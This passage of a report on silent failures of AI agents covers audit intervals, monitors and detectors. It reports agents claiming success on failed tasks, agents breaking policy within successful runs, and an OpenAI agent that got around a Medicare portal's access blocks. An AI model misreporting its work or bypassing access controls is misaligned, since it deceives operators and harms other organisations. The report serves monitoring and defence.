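Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which does not match either SIL 4 band. For functions needed rarely, the band's upper limit is 1 in 10,000 and its lower limit is 1 in 100,000. For functions needed often, the upper limit is 1 in 100 million per hour, 1,000 times lower than their figure. A rule that blocks refunds larger than the order would belong in the second group because it is needed every day.

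The standard calls a failure of the safety system dangerous if it could stop the system from doing its job. It then separates dangerous failures that automatic diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal from those that stay hidden. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostic tests detect:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of detected ones, so the undetected rate is λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC). Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the equivalent, for faults, of the catch rate for bad runs. It excludes faults found only by a proof test, a periodic inspection for hidden faults. If the agent's settings go wrong 0.08 times a week on average and automatic checks detect 75% of those faults, the undetected rate is 0.02 a week, or about one hidden fault a year.

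### How the audit interval limits hidden faults

For an agent, an audit can do the work of a proof test. Let λ be the undetected fault rate and T the time between audits, and assume that each audit finds any fault and that staff repair it at once. At time t after an audit, the chance that a fault is present is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance rises almost in a straight line from zero just after one audit to λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

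average chance of a hidden fault ≈ λT / 2

Considering a single fault gives the same result. The fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two audits, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ = 0.02 a week and audits happen every four weeks, the agent works under a hidden fault for 0.02 × 4 / 2 = 4% of the time. (This share of time is unrelated to the refund agent's 4% failure rate.) Weekly audits reduce it to 1%. The agent handles about 2,300 runs a week, so a fault affects about 4,600 runs if it lasts two weeks and 1,150 if it lasts half a week. Most months have no hidden fault, so a few months without problems don't show that the audits are frequent enough.

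Slow repairs reduce the benefit of frequent audits. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) presents formulas in which a hidden fault lasts, on average, for half the test interval plus the repair time. If the shop takes a week to correct a bad setting and leaves the agent running meanwhile, the agent is under a fault 6% of the time with audits every four weeks and 3% with weekly audits.

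When the harm is only financial, the shop can choose the audit interval that costs least. Let A be the cost of an audit and L the weekly loss while a fault is present. The average weekly cost is A/T + LλT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2A / λL). Suppose an audit of the settings costs $100 and a hidden fault makes an extra 1% of runs fail silently. That is 23 failures a week at $200 each, or $4,600. The best interval is then about a week and a half, at an average of $136 a week for audits and losses together. Weekly audits would bring that to $146, and audits every four weeks to $209.

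The FAA's limit is much tighter where a hidden fault could contribute to a disaster. FAA guidance uses the term "significant latent failure" for an undetected failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with another failure or event. If designers can't eliminate such a failure, they can comply by keeping its rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000, or by showing that it would last no more than one flight. Suppose the safeguard that restricts the refund agent to one customer's record breaks unnoticed at the same rate of 0.02 a week. To meet the 1-in-1,000 limit, the shop would have to test the safeguard about every eight hours.

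This limit works together with the overall ceiling of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. If a hidden fault is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure needed for a catastrophe can occur about once in a million flight hours, since multiplying the two gives one in a billion. If the second failure is ten times as frequent, the hidden fault has to be ten times as rare.

The FAA does not want periodic inspections to replace practical, reliable monitoring. Designers must first try to detect the fault as it occurs, then use frequent automatic self-checks, and only then depend on maintenance at longer intervals. The refund shop could likewise compare the agent's settings with an approved copy before every run and use audits to look for faults that this comparison can't reveal. The FAA also counts the loss of a warning as a failure in its own right, and treats it as major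 unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Monitoring therefore needs a separate alarm that goes off when the monitor stops working.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The formula assumes that faults arise at random and at a steady rate, as failures of electronic parts roughly do during their normal working life. Rausand contrasts these random hardware failures with systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a software error, and recur until someone changes the design or procedure. Many agent faults are systematic. If the refund agent misreads orders in Japanese yen, it may have done so since its first day, and replacing it with an identical copy will not fix the error.

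A systematic fault that affects yen orders can still produce failures at a measurable rate, because customers with those orders arrive more or less at random. But that rate holds only for the current mix of customers, and a sale in Japan could multiply it overnight. Because complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance as a way to address design errors, rather than relying on a failure rate alone. Development assurance is a disciplined process for checking requirements, design and implementation, and it becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows.

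Systematic faults also weaken backups. Suppose two safeguards each develop hidden faults at a rate of λ = 0.02 a week, and the shop tests both every T = 4 weeks. If the faults are independent, both safeguards are down at the same time only about (λT)² / 3, or 0.2%, of the time. The formulas in IEC 61508 include a factor, β, for the share of faults that affect both safeguards at once. With β at 10%, the figure rises to about 0.6%, and shared faults account for most of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail. The shop would therefore gain little from a second AI judge that makes the same mistakes as the first.

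Audits can also miss faults. If each audit has only an even chance of finding a fault, four-weekly audits leave a fault in place for an average of six weeks instead of two, and the agent works with a fault about 11% of the time. With weekly audits, the share is about 3%. More frequent audits help here because each is another chance to find the fault, but they don't help with faults that no audit can reveal, such as when auditors check refunds against the same wrong price list that the agent uses. If a tenth of the hidden faults are like that and persist until the shop replaces the system after a year, they alone leave the agent working with a fault for about 5% of that year. If audits catch all the other faults, moving from four-weekly to weekly audits would cut the total from roughly 9% to 6%, which is proportionally a much smaller gain than the original fall from 4% to 1%.

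The fault rate is hard to know. At 0.02 faults a week, the shop would wait about a year on average for its first hidden fault, and by then it may have changed the model, the instructions or the tools. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires with such changes and that engineers should document each one and retest the affected parts. A new model version may remove old faults and introduce new ones, so the shop can't assume the old rate still applies. It would be safer to audit more often after each change and lengthen the interval only as new evidence accumulates.

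### What law and official guidance require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is less specific than aviation guidance. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers the system's whole life and leaves only risks the provider judges acceptable. The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. Neither article gives a maximum failure rate or an audit interval.

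These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 (according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (according to the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A refund agent for an online shop would probably fall into neither group.

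National Law Review notes that medical devices are among the products with the later date, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to them. That regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, a test closer to ALARP than to a fixed ceiling. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level.

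The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 NIST draft on testing AI systems in four stages: stating the objectives, building evaluations for the setting, taking the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. The draft gives guidance on producing evidence about an agent, but the operator still has to decide what failure rate the evidence must rule out. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems in the EU to make that decision before they test.

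## How agents fail silently, and how often

To decide what failure rate its evidence must rule out, an operator needs to know roughly how often agents fail without anyone noticing. Measuring this requires a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the agent or the monitor. Simulated tasks provide one because the test software can check the final database against its expected contents, but the resulting failure rates apply to artificial conditions. Real deployments often lack such a record, and much of the evidence from them consists of incidents that someone eventually discovered. These incidents show how failures stay hidden, but not how common they are.

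### Failed tasks that agents report as done

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks for an airline, an online retailer and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, the agent replies and uses tools such as a booking system, and a program compares the final state with the correct one. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

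The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. To find the false successes, Advani searched each closing message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. A failed run counts as a false success if the message contains a claim and no admission, and as an honest failure if it contains an admission and no claim. Failed runs whose messages contain both or neither count as unclear.

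| Domain | Runs | Failures | Reported as done | Admitted | Unclear | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

In 616 runs, or 6% of the total, the agent claimed to have finished a task it had failed. In the retail tasks, this happened in about one run in ten. The average understates the problem for a shop because telecom tasks made up two-fifths of the runs and produced almost none of these false successes.

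The retail tasks are harder than most refunds, so the refund agent's 4% failure rate is well below the 22% in retail. But suppose its 400 failures a month divided the same way as the retail failures. It would report about 188 of them as done and admit 112. If the shop relied only on the agent's admissions, it would catch 28% of failures. The 112 surfaced failures and 288 silent ones would cost about $58,700 a month against savings of $60,000, so the shop would gain about $1,300 a month, compared with $36,000 under its present monitor.

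Text patterns are a crude way to label runs, so Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand, 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The human labels matched the originals 91.5% of the time. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, matched the human labels 83.5% of the time. The check left out the 361 unclear runs. If none of those were false successes and 8% of the other labels were wrong, false successes would make up about 33% of failures. If all of the unclear runs were false successes, the share would be 56%.

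The labels also combine two kinds of error, claiming an action that never happened and taking the action but getting it wrong. The phrases show what the agent claimed, and the program shows that the final state was wrong, but neither proves that the claimed action never happened. An agent that refunded $400 when $40 was due, and truthfully said so, would count as a false success. This matters when choosing a check, because one that only confirms that a refund exists would catch a missing refund but not an excessive one.

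The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Anthropic models at 30% to 35%. At the refund agent's failure rate, that range would mean 52 to 316 false successes a month. The Qwen model generates a long chain of reasoning before it acts, but this did not prevent false successes. In those cases, the model reasoned about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

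Each percentage is a share of that model's own failures, so a model with a higher percentage may still mislead an operator less often. A model that failed in 10% of runs and reported 79% of those as done would mislead the operator in about 8% of runs. One that failed in 30% and reported 35% of those as done would do so in more than 10%. All eight models predate June 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore measure both the failure rate and the share of failures that the agent reports as failures.

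The study also includes older runs from AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated personal apps, with models from before 2025. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels did not depend on wording. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict, though that rate is now mainly of historical interest. The analysis had to exclude two other agent designs because they recorded "success" in all 2,602 runs where they gave a verdict, so the field would not have helped an operator tell failures from successes.

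### Why an agent's report can be wrong

An agent's report is generated text and need not match the outcome. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small experiment with agents that operate web pages. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted each of four tasks 20 times. After each run, a separate program checked the page against a condition that the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and it never correctly reported a failure.

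The results varied sharply by task. Both models could log in to a website reliably, but on a counting task Mistral Small failed silently in 18 of 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b in all 20. On a deletion task, Mistral Small failed silently 12 times and gpt-oss-120b twice. Neither model was more reliable overall, which suggests that an operator can't infer the silent failure rate on one task from the rate on another.

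A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, failed the login task by logging itself out. It entered the username and password, correctly took the appearance of a "Logout" link as evidence that it had logged in, and then clicked the link. It then reported that the "Login" link showed a successful login. This happened in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60% under nearly identical settings. With three harmless links added above "Logout", none of 26 runs failed this way. The agent still did not recognise when it had finished, but its extra click no longer did any damage. Another change to the page could bring the failure back.

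One developer designed, ran and checked the whole experiment, nobody has replicated it, and the provider has since withdrawn the Llama model. The experiment's most useful result may be an exception. When the developer cut off the session halfway through the login task, the login page reappeared, which made the failure plainly visible. Mistral Small noticed the page and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

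Something similar may explain why agents in the telecom tasks admitted 79% of their failures. The simulated customer in those tasks can also act on the system and check the result, so is more likely to contradict a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on a single domain with 15 false successes. The search phrases may also fit telecom less well, because many of them concern bookings, orders and refunds. But that can't account for the whole difference. Even if every unclear telecom failure were a false success, false successes would make up 21% of telecom failures, less than half the share in retail.

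A customer waiting for a refund can't yet check whether it was sent, so the shop would have to look up the payment itself before the agent closes the conversation. If the shop finds no payment, the agent has an explicit error to respond to.

### Judges and text classifiers on the same runs

An operator might instead ask an AI judge to read the record of each run. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five different prompts, and measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

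The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when it read the run without the agent's closing message, which means it would still rank the two runs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help; it scored 0.63.

Advani attributes the poor results to confident language. Three of the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for runs that claimed success than for runs that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. This can't be the full explanation, because removing the closing message raised AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly lowered it for another, DeepSeek-R1. A judge that reads only the transcript may also lack the information it needs, for example when the order system returns a wrong price. Several of the judges were already old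 when Advani tested them, and stronger ones may do better.

Simple text classifiers performed much better. Advani trained them on the frequencies of words and word pairs in runs with known outcomes, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds.

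Comparing 72% with 13% exaggerates the classifier's lead over the judge, because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published figures imply that they made up nearly half of the runs there, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch at most about a fifth of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The classifier still appears better on AUROC, which does not depend on how common false successes are.

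The 72% is probably also too high for new tasks. Advani reports catch rates of 51% and 89% when the classifier flags 5% and 20% of runs, which together with the 72% imply an AUROC of about 0.91. That is closer to the classifier's results on an easier test, where the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. The pool also contained only true and false successes, whereas a working monitor would have to handle honest and unclear failures too.

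The classifier loses more accuracy when it is used in a different business. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.83, but the refund shop would first have to find those 100 false successes some other way. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs people should review, and checking the outcome directly where the stakes are high.

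### Correct results that broke the rules

A direct check of the outcome would still miss corrupt success. Cao and colleagues looked for it in successful runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They had GPT-5 read the full record of each run and look for six types of violation by the agent: breaking policy, misstating policy, misreporting data, misreporting its own actions, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered.

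Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the task domain.

| Model | Retail successes | Retail successes without a violation | Airline successes | Airline successes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

GPT-5 failed in 21% of retail runs when the benchmark checked only results, and in 42% when it also counted rule violations. Of the other two models, Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but far fewer without a violation, so an operator choosing by completion rate would have picked the model that broke more rules.

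These numbers include minor lapses. A run fails the stricter test if the agent makes a forbidden payment, but also if it leaves one question unanswered. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. In the airline tasks, actions against policy made up about 35% of GPT-5's violations, and misstatements of policy made up another 30%. Under the refund agent's definition of failure, skipping the identity check always counts, but a loosely worded explanation of the returns policy counts only if it breaks a stated rule or causes harm. The shop would therefore probably find a lower rate of corrupt success than the stricter test would.

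Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and may have treated them more leniently than the other models' runs. The agents and the judge predate mid-2026.

### Errors that disappear between components

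Wu's study of a single personal assistant shows how long silent failures can last in a working system, which benchmark runs are too short to show. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and sending the user an evening digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The shortest silent failure lasted 13 hours and the longest 60 days. At the refund agent's pace, those periods would cover about 180 and 20,000 runs.

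In the 13-hour incident, the assistant's agent wrote "task complete" in a file that looked like an ordinary notes file. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word from outgoing messages, so every reply reached the user empty. Each part worked as designed, and none produced an error.

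In the 60-day incident, a backup was failing because the operating system had denied scheduled jobs access to the external disk. When Wu investigated, the same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the empty results were recorded as normal. Diagnostic tools need to distinguish between finding no problem and being unable to check.

Other error messages lost the cause of the failure as they passed through the system. One evening digest failed for two days because a provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included that reason, but three programs in turn repackaged or shortened it, and the alert that reached Wu read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The refund shop would have the same problem if its payment company rejected a refund because a card had expired and the agent received only a general error.

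The monitor had hidden faults too. Of its 827 automatic checks, 67 ran no code because their instructions were stored under the wrong label, and still passed for months. Wu found them after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which failed to raise an alarm. Planting a known failure tests whether a check works in a way that a long series of passes does not.

Wu classifies four of the 22 incidents as cases where the system turned an error or unrelated text into a plausible message. One was the invented report of a crisis at Hugging Face. In another, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question about half an hour later, the assistant told the user to change the computer's security settings. In the third, the model received an unlabeled list of research papers and announced a software release that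 had never happened. The fourth involved no invention by a model. After a call to the model failed, a script sent leftover headings as the weekly review and recorded that the model had written it.

Wu therefore mainly changed the surrounding software, sending error messages to a separate channel, removing alerts from the chat history and labelling the source of each piece of text before the model received it. Wu used instructions not to invent facts only as a last layer of defence.

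People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, found almost none. This is partly because a problem that a test caught in time would not have entered Wu's collection of incidents. The 70% therefore describes only failures that escaped the automatic checks, and does not measure how many failures those checks stopped.

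Reading the output can also reveal errors more easily in a digest than in a refund. A user may recognise a strange news item, but a confirmation of a refund that never happened looks the same as a real one. The shop's reviewers would need the payment record as well as the message.

Wu also reviewed whether automatic checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. The checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them. In 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the problem if it recurred. Most of the original misses were types of failure that nobody had thought to check for. Passing many checks is therefore good evidence that old failures have not returned, but much weaker evidence that there are no new ones.

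All of this evidence comes from one system, whose operator classified the incidents and may have been unusually attentive. The study omits failures that nobody had discovered by its end, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. The 22 incidents also don't give a failure rate per run, since one incident might affect a single message and another thousands.

### Late discovery in the Medicare case

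On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for data on public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks". The portal held aggregate statistics rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

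Neither organisation raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the company's own account. The review followed a separate July incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The notice went to a public inbox, where staff read it the next day. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

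Nobody at OpenAI knew about the failure for about eight weeks, and Services Australia did not find out until nearly four weeks after OpenAI did. Until then, the agency could not inspect its own system or close the gap in its defences. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first, and later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An operator whose agent can affect other organisations therefore needs a deadline for telling them about a failure as well as one for detecting it.

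The August review, much like an audit, found the access because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' actions and someone went back to read them. But another incident had prompted the review, so the discovery depended partly on luck. With a fixed audit schedule, the delay would have depended on how often audits took place and whether the auditors recognised the problem.

Early reports said the agent might have affected three other government sites. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that later checks found only normal access to public information there. It also says the Medicare access happened during an internal evaluation, so the case is weak evidence about agents deployed for customers. The case still shows that an agent can break through another organisation's access controls without setting off an alarm at either organisation.

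### What share of reported incidents were silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and that an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. The incidents were drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. The figure does not measure how common silent failures are among all runs or all failures, because the collection includes only failures that were discovered and were serious enough for someone to write about.

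The classification is also doubtful. One of the incidents is the British Post Office scandal, in which Horizon, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Five of the 19 silent incidents belong to a class that Bajaj treats as silent by definition, because the system for measuring quality was at fault. Without that class, 14 of 31 incidents would be silent, or 45%. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents they compared, but they did not compare judgments of whether the incidents were silent. Two of the paper's references give the identifiers of the studies by Advani and Wu but list different authors and titles.

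Bajaj also proposes limits on failures per 1,000 requests: 1 for critical decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. More severe failures count for more, up to a weight of 3. Bajaj links the strictest limit to financial regulation and the EU's AI Act, though the Act sets no such number. The credit system in the paper's worked example has 5 weighted failures in 100,000 requests, which is 5% of its allowance, not the 50% the paper gives.

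More seriously, the formula counts only the failures the operator observes. The refund agent's 300 confirmed failures a month come to 30 per 1,000 runs, six times the customer-service limit if each has a weight of 1. If the monitor caught only 10% of the agent's 400 monthly failures, the shop would confirm 40, or 4 per 1,000 runs. The agent would then be within the limit, even though it would have 360 silent failures a month instead of 100.

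## What automatic checks and human reviewers catch

The shop could confirm 40 failures a month or 300, depending on the evidence its monitor reads. An error code shows whether a tool accepted an instruction, a transcript shows what the agent wrote and did, and a payment record shows where the money went. A check can't flag a failure that leaves no trace in the evidence it reads. The table gives examples for the refund agent.

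| Check | What it reads | A failure it can flag | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error codes and timing | Tool responses and elapsed time | The payment system rejects the refund | The agent pays $400 instead of $40 |
| Completion check | The last step and the list of actions | The agent ends the run without a payment | The agent pays the wrong amount |
| Comparison with final records | The payment and order databases | A refund is missing or too large | The agent skips the identity check |
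| AI judge | The transcript | The agent skips the identity check | The order system supplies a wrong price |
| Distance detector | How far a run differs from normal ones | The agent behaves unusually | The agent makes the same mistake routinely |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer opens | Any of these, with the right records | An error that looks normal in those records |

### Error codes, completion checks and final records

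Error codes are easy to check and work well when a tool fails outright. They are less useful for judging the whole run, because an agent can recover from an error or fail without one. Naagarajan and Streif measured this on 165 runs from SILENT-Bench, their collection of simulated customer-service runs. As a predictor of run failure, the presence of a tool error had an AUROC of 0.684, where 0.5 is random guessing.

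Run length is an even less dependable signal. In a larger set of 660 runs, failed airline runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones (AUROC 0.740), but failed retail runs tended to have slightly shorter ones (0.456). An alarm for long runs would therefore not help identify failures in the retail tasks.

Completion checks detect when an agent hasn't done the work. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, ran agents on 30 tasks without planting any faults, and 11 runs failed. In seven of those, the agent stopped before finishing. A five-line program that checked only whether the last step was empty or contained nothing but a tool call caught all seven, with no false alarms. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 65%.

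The same program would miss a refund agent that explains the returns policy and says goodbye without issuing the refund, because the last step contains a normal reply. Dubey also tested stricter checks. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. On 120 new runs, collected after the checks were final, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures. Adding the check for required calls raised that to 93%, with no false alarms in 64 good runs.

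Those tasks came with a known list of required calls. In a refund conversation, the agent should pay if the request is valid and refuse if it isn't, so the right actions vary by case. The shop would have to write its returns policy into ordinary software before it could check for missing payments this way.

Recomputing a total also can't reveal a wrong input. The $89 refund for a $39 item, for instance, agrees with everything in the agent's record. Dubey concludes that a monitor can't detect a plausible but wrong value without an outside reference. For the refund agent, that reference could be the payment company's record of what the customer paid.

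Comparing the final records with the correct result avoids most of these problems, which is why benchmarks use it. Benchmark designers write the correct result in advance, but the shop would have to work it out for each customer, which amounts to handling each refund twice. The shop can more easily enforce partial rules, such as no refund above the order value and no order marked "refunded" without a matching payment, but these rules still miss corrupt success.

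A comparison at the end of a run may also come too late. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs to see whether the correct actions could still have produced the right result. In 442 failed retail runs by a small Llama model, the agent had made the goal unreachable in only 2%, so a check at the end could usually still have led to a repair. GPT-4.1, tested on a newer version of the benchmark, had made the goal unreachable in 63% of 60 failed retail runs. Both the agent and the benchmark changed, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

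Flagging a failure earlier may let the agent correct it. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs from an earlier step. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Supplying the details of the error, often including the correct total, fixed only 36%, so the benefit did not come from giving the agent the answer. If this held for refunds, some surfaced failures would cost the shop much less than $10. However, the study has a single author and uses simple tasks, and a retry can't help when a tool keeps returning the same bad result.

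### AI judges and notes that never reach the gate

An AI judge can look for failures that nobody has written a rule for, but its findings are useful only if they lead to action. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chat agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Before release, a program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. An AI judge scored each one, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed.

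The gate flagged none of the conversations in a batch of 100, but people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects across the study included carts containing items the customer had not ordered and orders placed without clear confirmation. The 23 defects cannot be read as a failure rate, because one defect can affect several conversations.

In a corpus of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate flagged none. The gate did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it had flagged 121, all because the agent had not responded.

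The judge's scoring form made the problem even harder to see. It had categories for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalising the service, but none for keeping track of the order. Of the 125 notes, 114 were about a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand tone. Someone reading only the scores would have thought the agent's problem was its tone rather than its handling of orders.

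Failing to detect a problem and failing to pass the finding on need different fixes. A better judge would not have helped while the gate did not use its notes. Connecting the notes to the gate might not have been enough either, because nobody checked how many of the notes were correct. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would have stopped 57% of the conversations.

The company studied its own product, a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and the test conversations were weighted towards difficult situations. The exact catch rate is therefore a poor guide to other agents. The missing connection is a more reliable finding because it comes from the software and its logs. The refund shop could test for the same fault by planting one bad run and checking whether the alarm reaches a reviewer.

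Judges can also catch much less than operators expect. Dubey's initial cost analysis assumed a judge would catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of good runs. When Dubey tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts, it caught 55% and flagged 5%. If the refund shop replaced its monitor with a judge, it would expect to net about $47,000 a month at the assumed rates, before paying for the judge. At the measured rates it would net about $19,000, compared with $36,000 under its present monitor.

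A small open model, Mistral-Small-24B, performed even worse on SILENT-Bench, where it called 99% of runs failures. When Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability of failure the model assigned, the AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing. They explain that success depends on the database's final state, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a person as a failed one. They tested one prompt, and stronger judges may do better, though Advani's five judges also struggled to recognise false successes. A judge that could query the database would have the missing evidence, but an ordinary program can often make the same comparison more cheaply.

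### Distance from normal runs

Another kind of detector needs no examples of failure. The operator collects runs known to have succeeded, and a program flags later runs that differ too much from them. Naagarajan and Streif measured the difference using activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations in the model's last layer just before each of the agent's steps.

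Let hᵢ be one of the d activations recorded at a step, and let μᵢ and σᵢ be its mean and standard deviation across successful runs. The distance of the step from normal is:

z = √[(1/d) × Σ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²]

A typical step from a successful run scores about 1. A whole run gets the score of its most unusual step, so one strange action in a long conversation is enough to raise an alarm.

This detector reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the 660 runs, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for comparing the text with that of successful runs. It did much worse on silent failures with no surface trace. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes from two sets of runs, the AUROC fell to 0.624. The 95% interval was 0.523 to 0.720, so the detector was better than guessing, but perhaps only slightly.

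Operators who rent a model through another company's service usually can't read its activations. The agent tested here was a small model that failed in about 90% of the runs, so a more capable agent may leave different traces. Detectors of this kind flag unusual behaviour, which isn't the same as wrong behaviour. If the refund agent has misread yen orders since its first day and the shop never noticed, those runs may be part of what the shop counts as normal.

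Dubey built detectors that need only the agent's text, tool use and other visible behaviour. On an outside set of runs with safety labels, one detector caught 51% of the cases where the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of the cases where it gave inaccurate information. This suggests the detector is better at finding strange actions than false statements.

A detector's baseline for normal behaviour also becomes outdated when the agent changes. Dubey calibrated a detector on one model and applied it to another doing the same work. It flagged 75% of good runs and ranked failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527. The AUROC rose to 0.885 after the detector was recalibrated on the second model's successful runs. An operator that switches models therefore has to collect new successful runs before the detector works again, and during that time it knows least about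 how the new model fails.

### Why rare failures make most alarms false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. With failure rate p, catch rate r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

The table keeps the refund agent's 75% catch rate and 2% false-alarm rate, and changes only how often the agent fails.

| Failure rate | Failures flagged in 10,000 runs | Good runs flagged | Precision |
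|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 300 | 192 | 61% |
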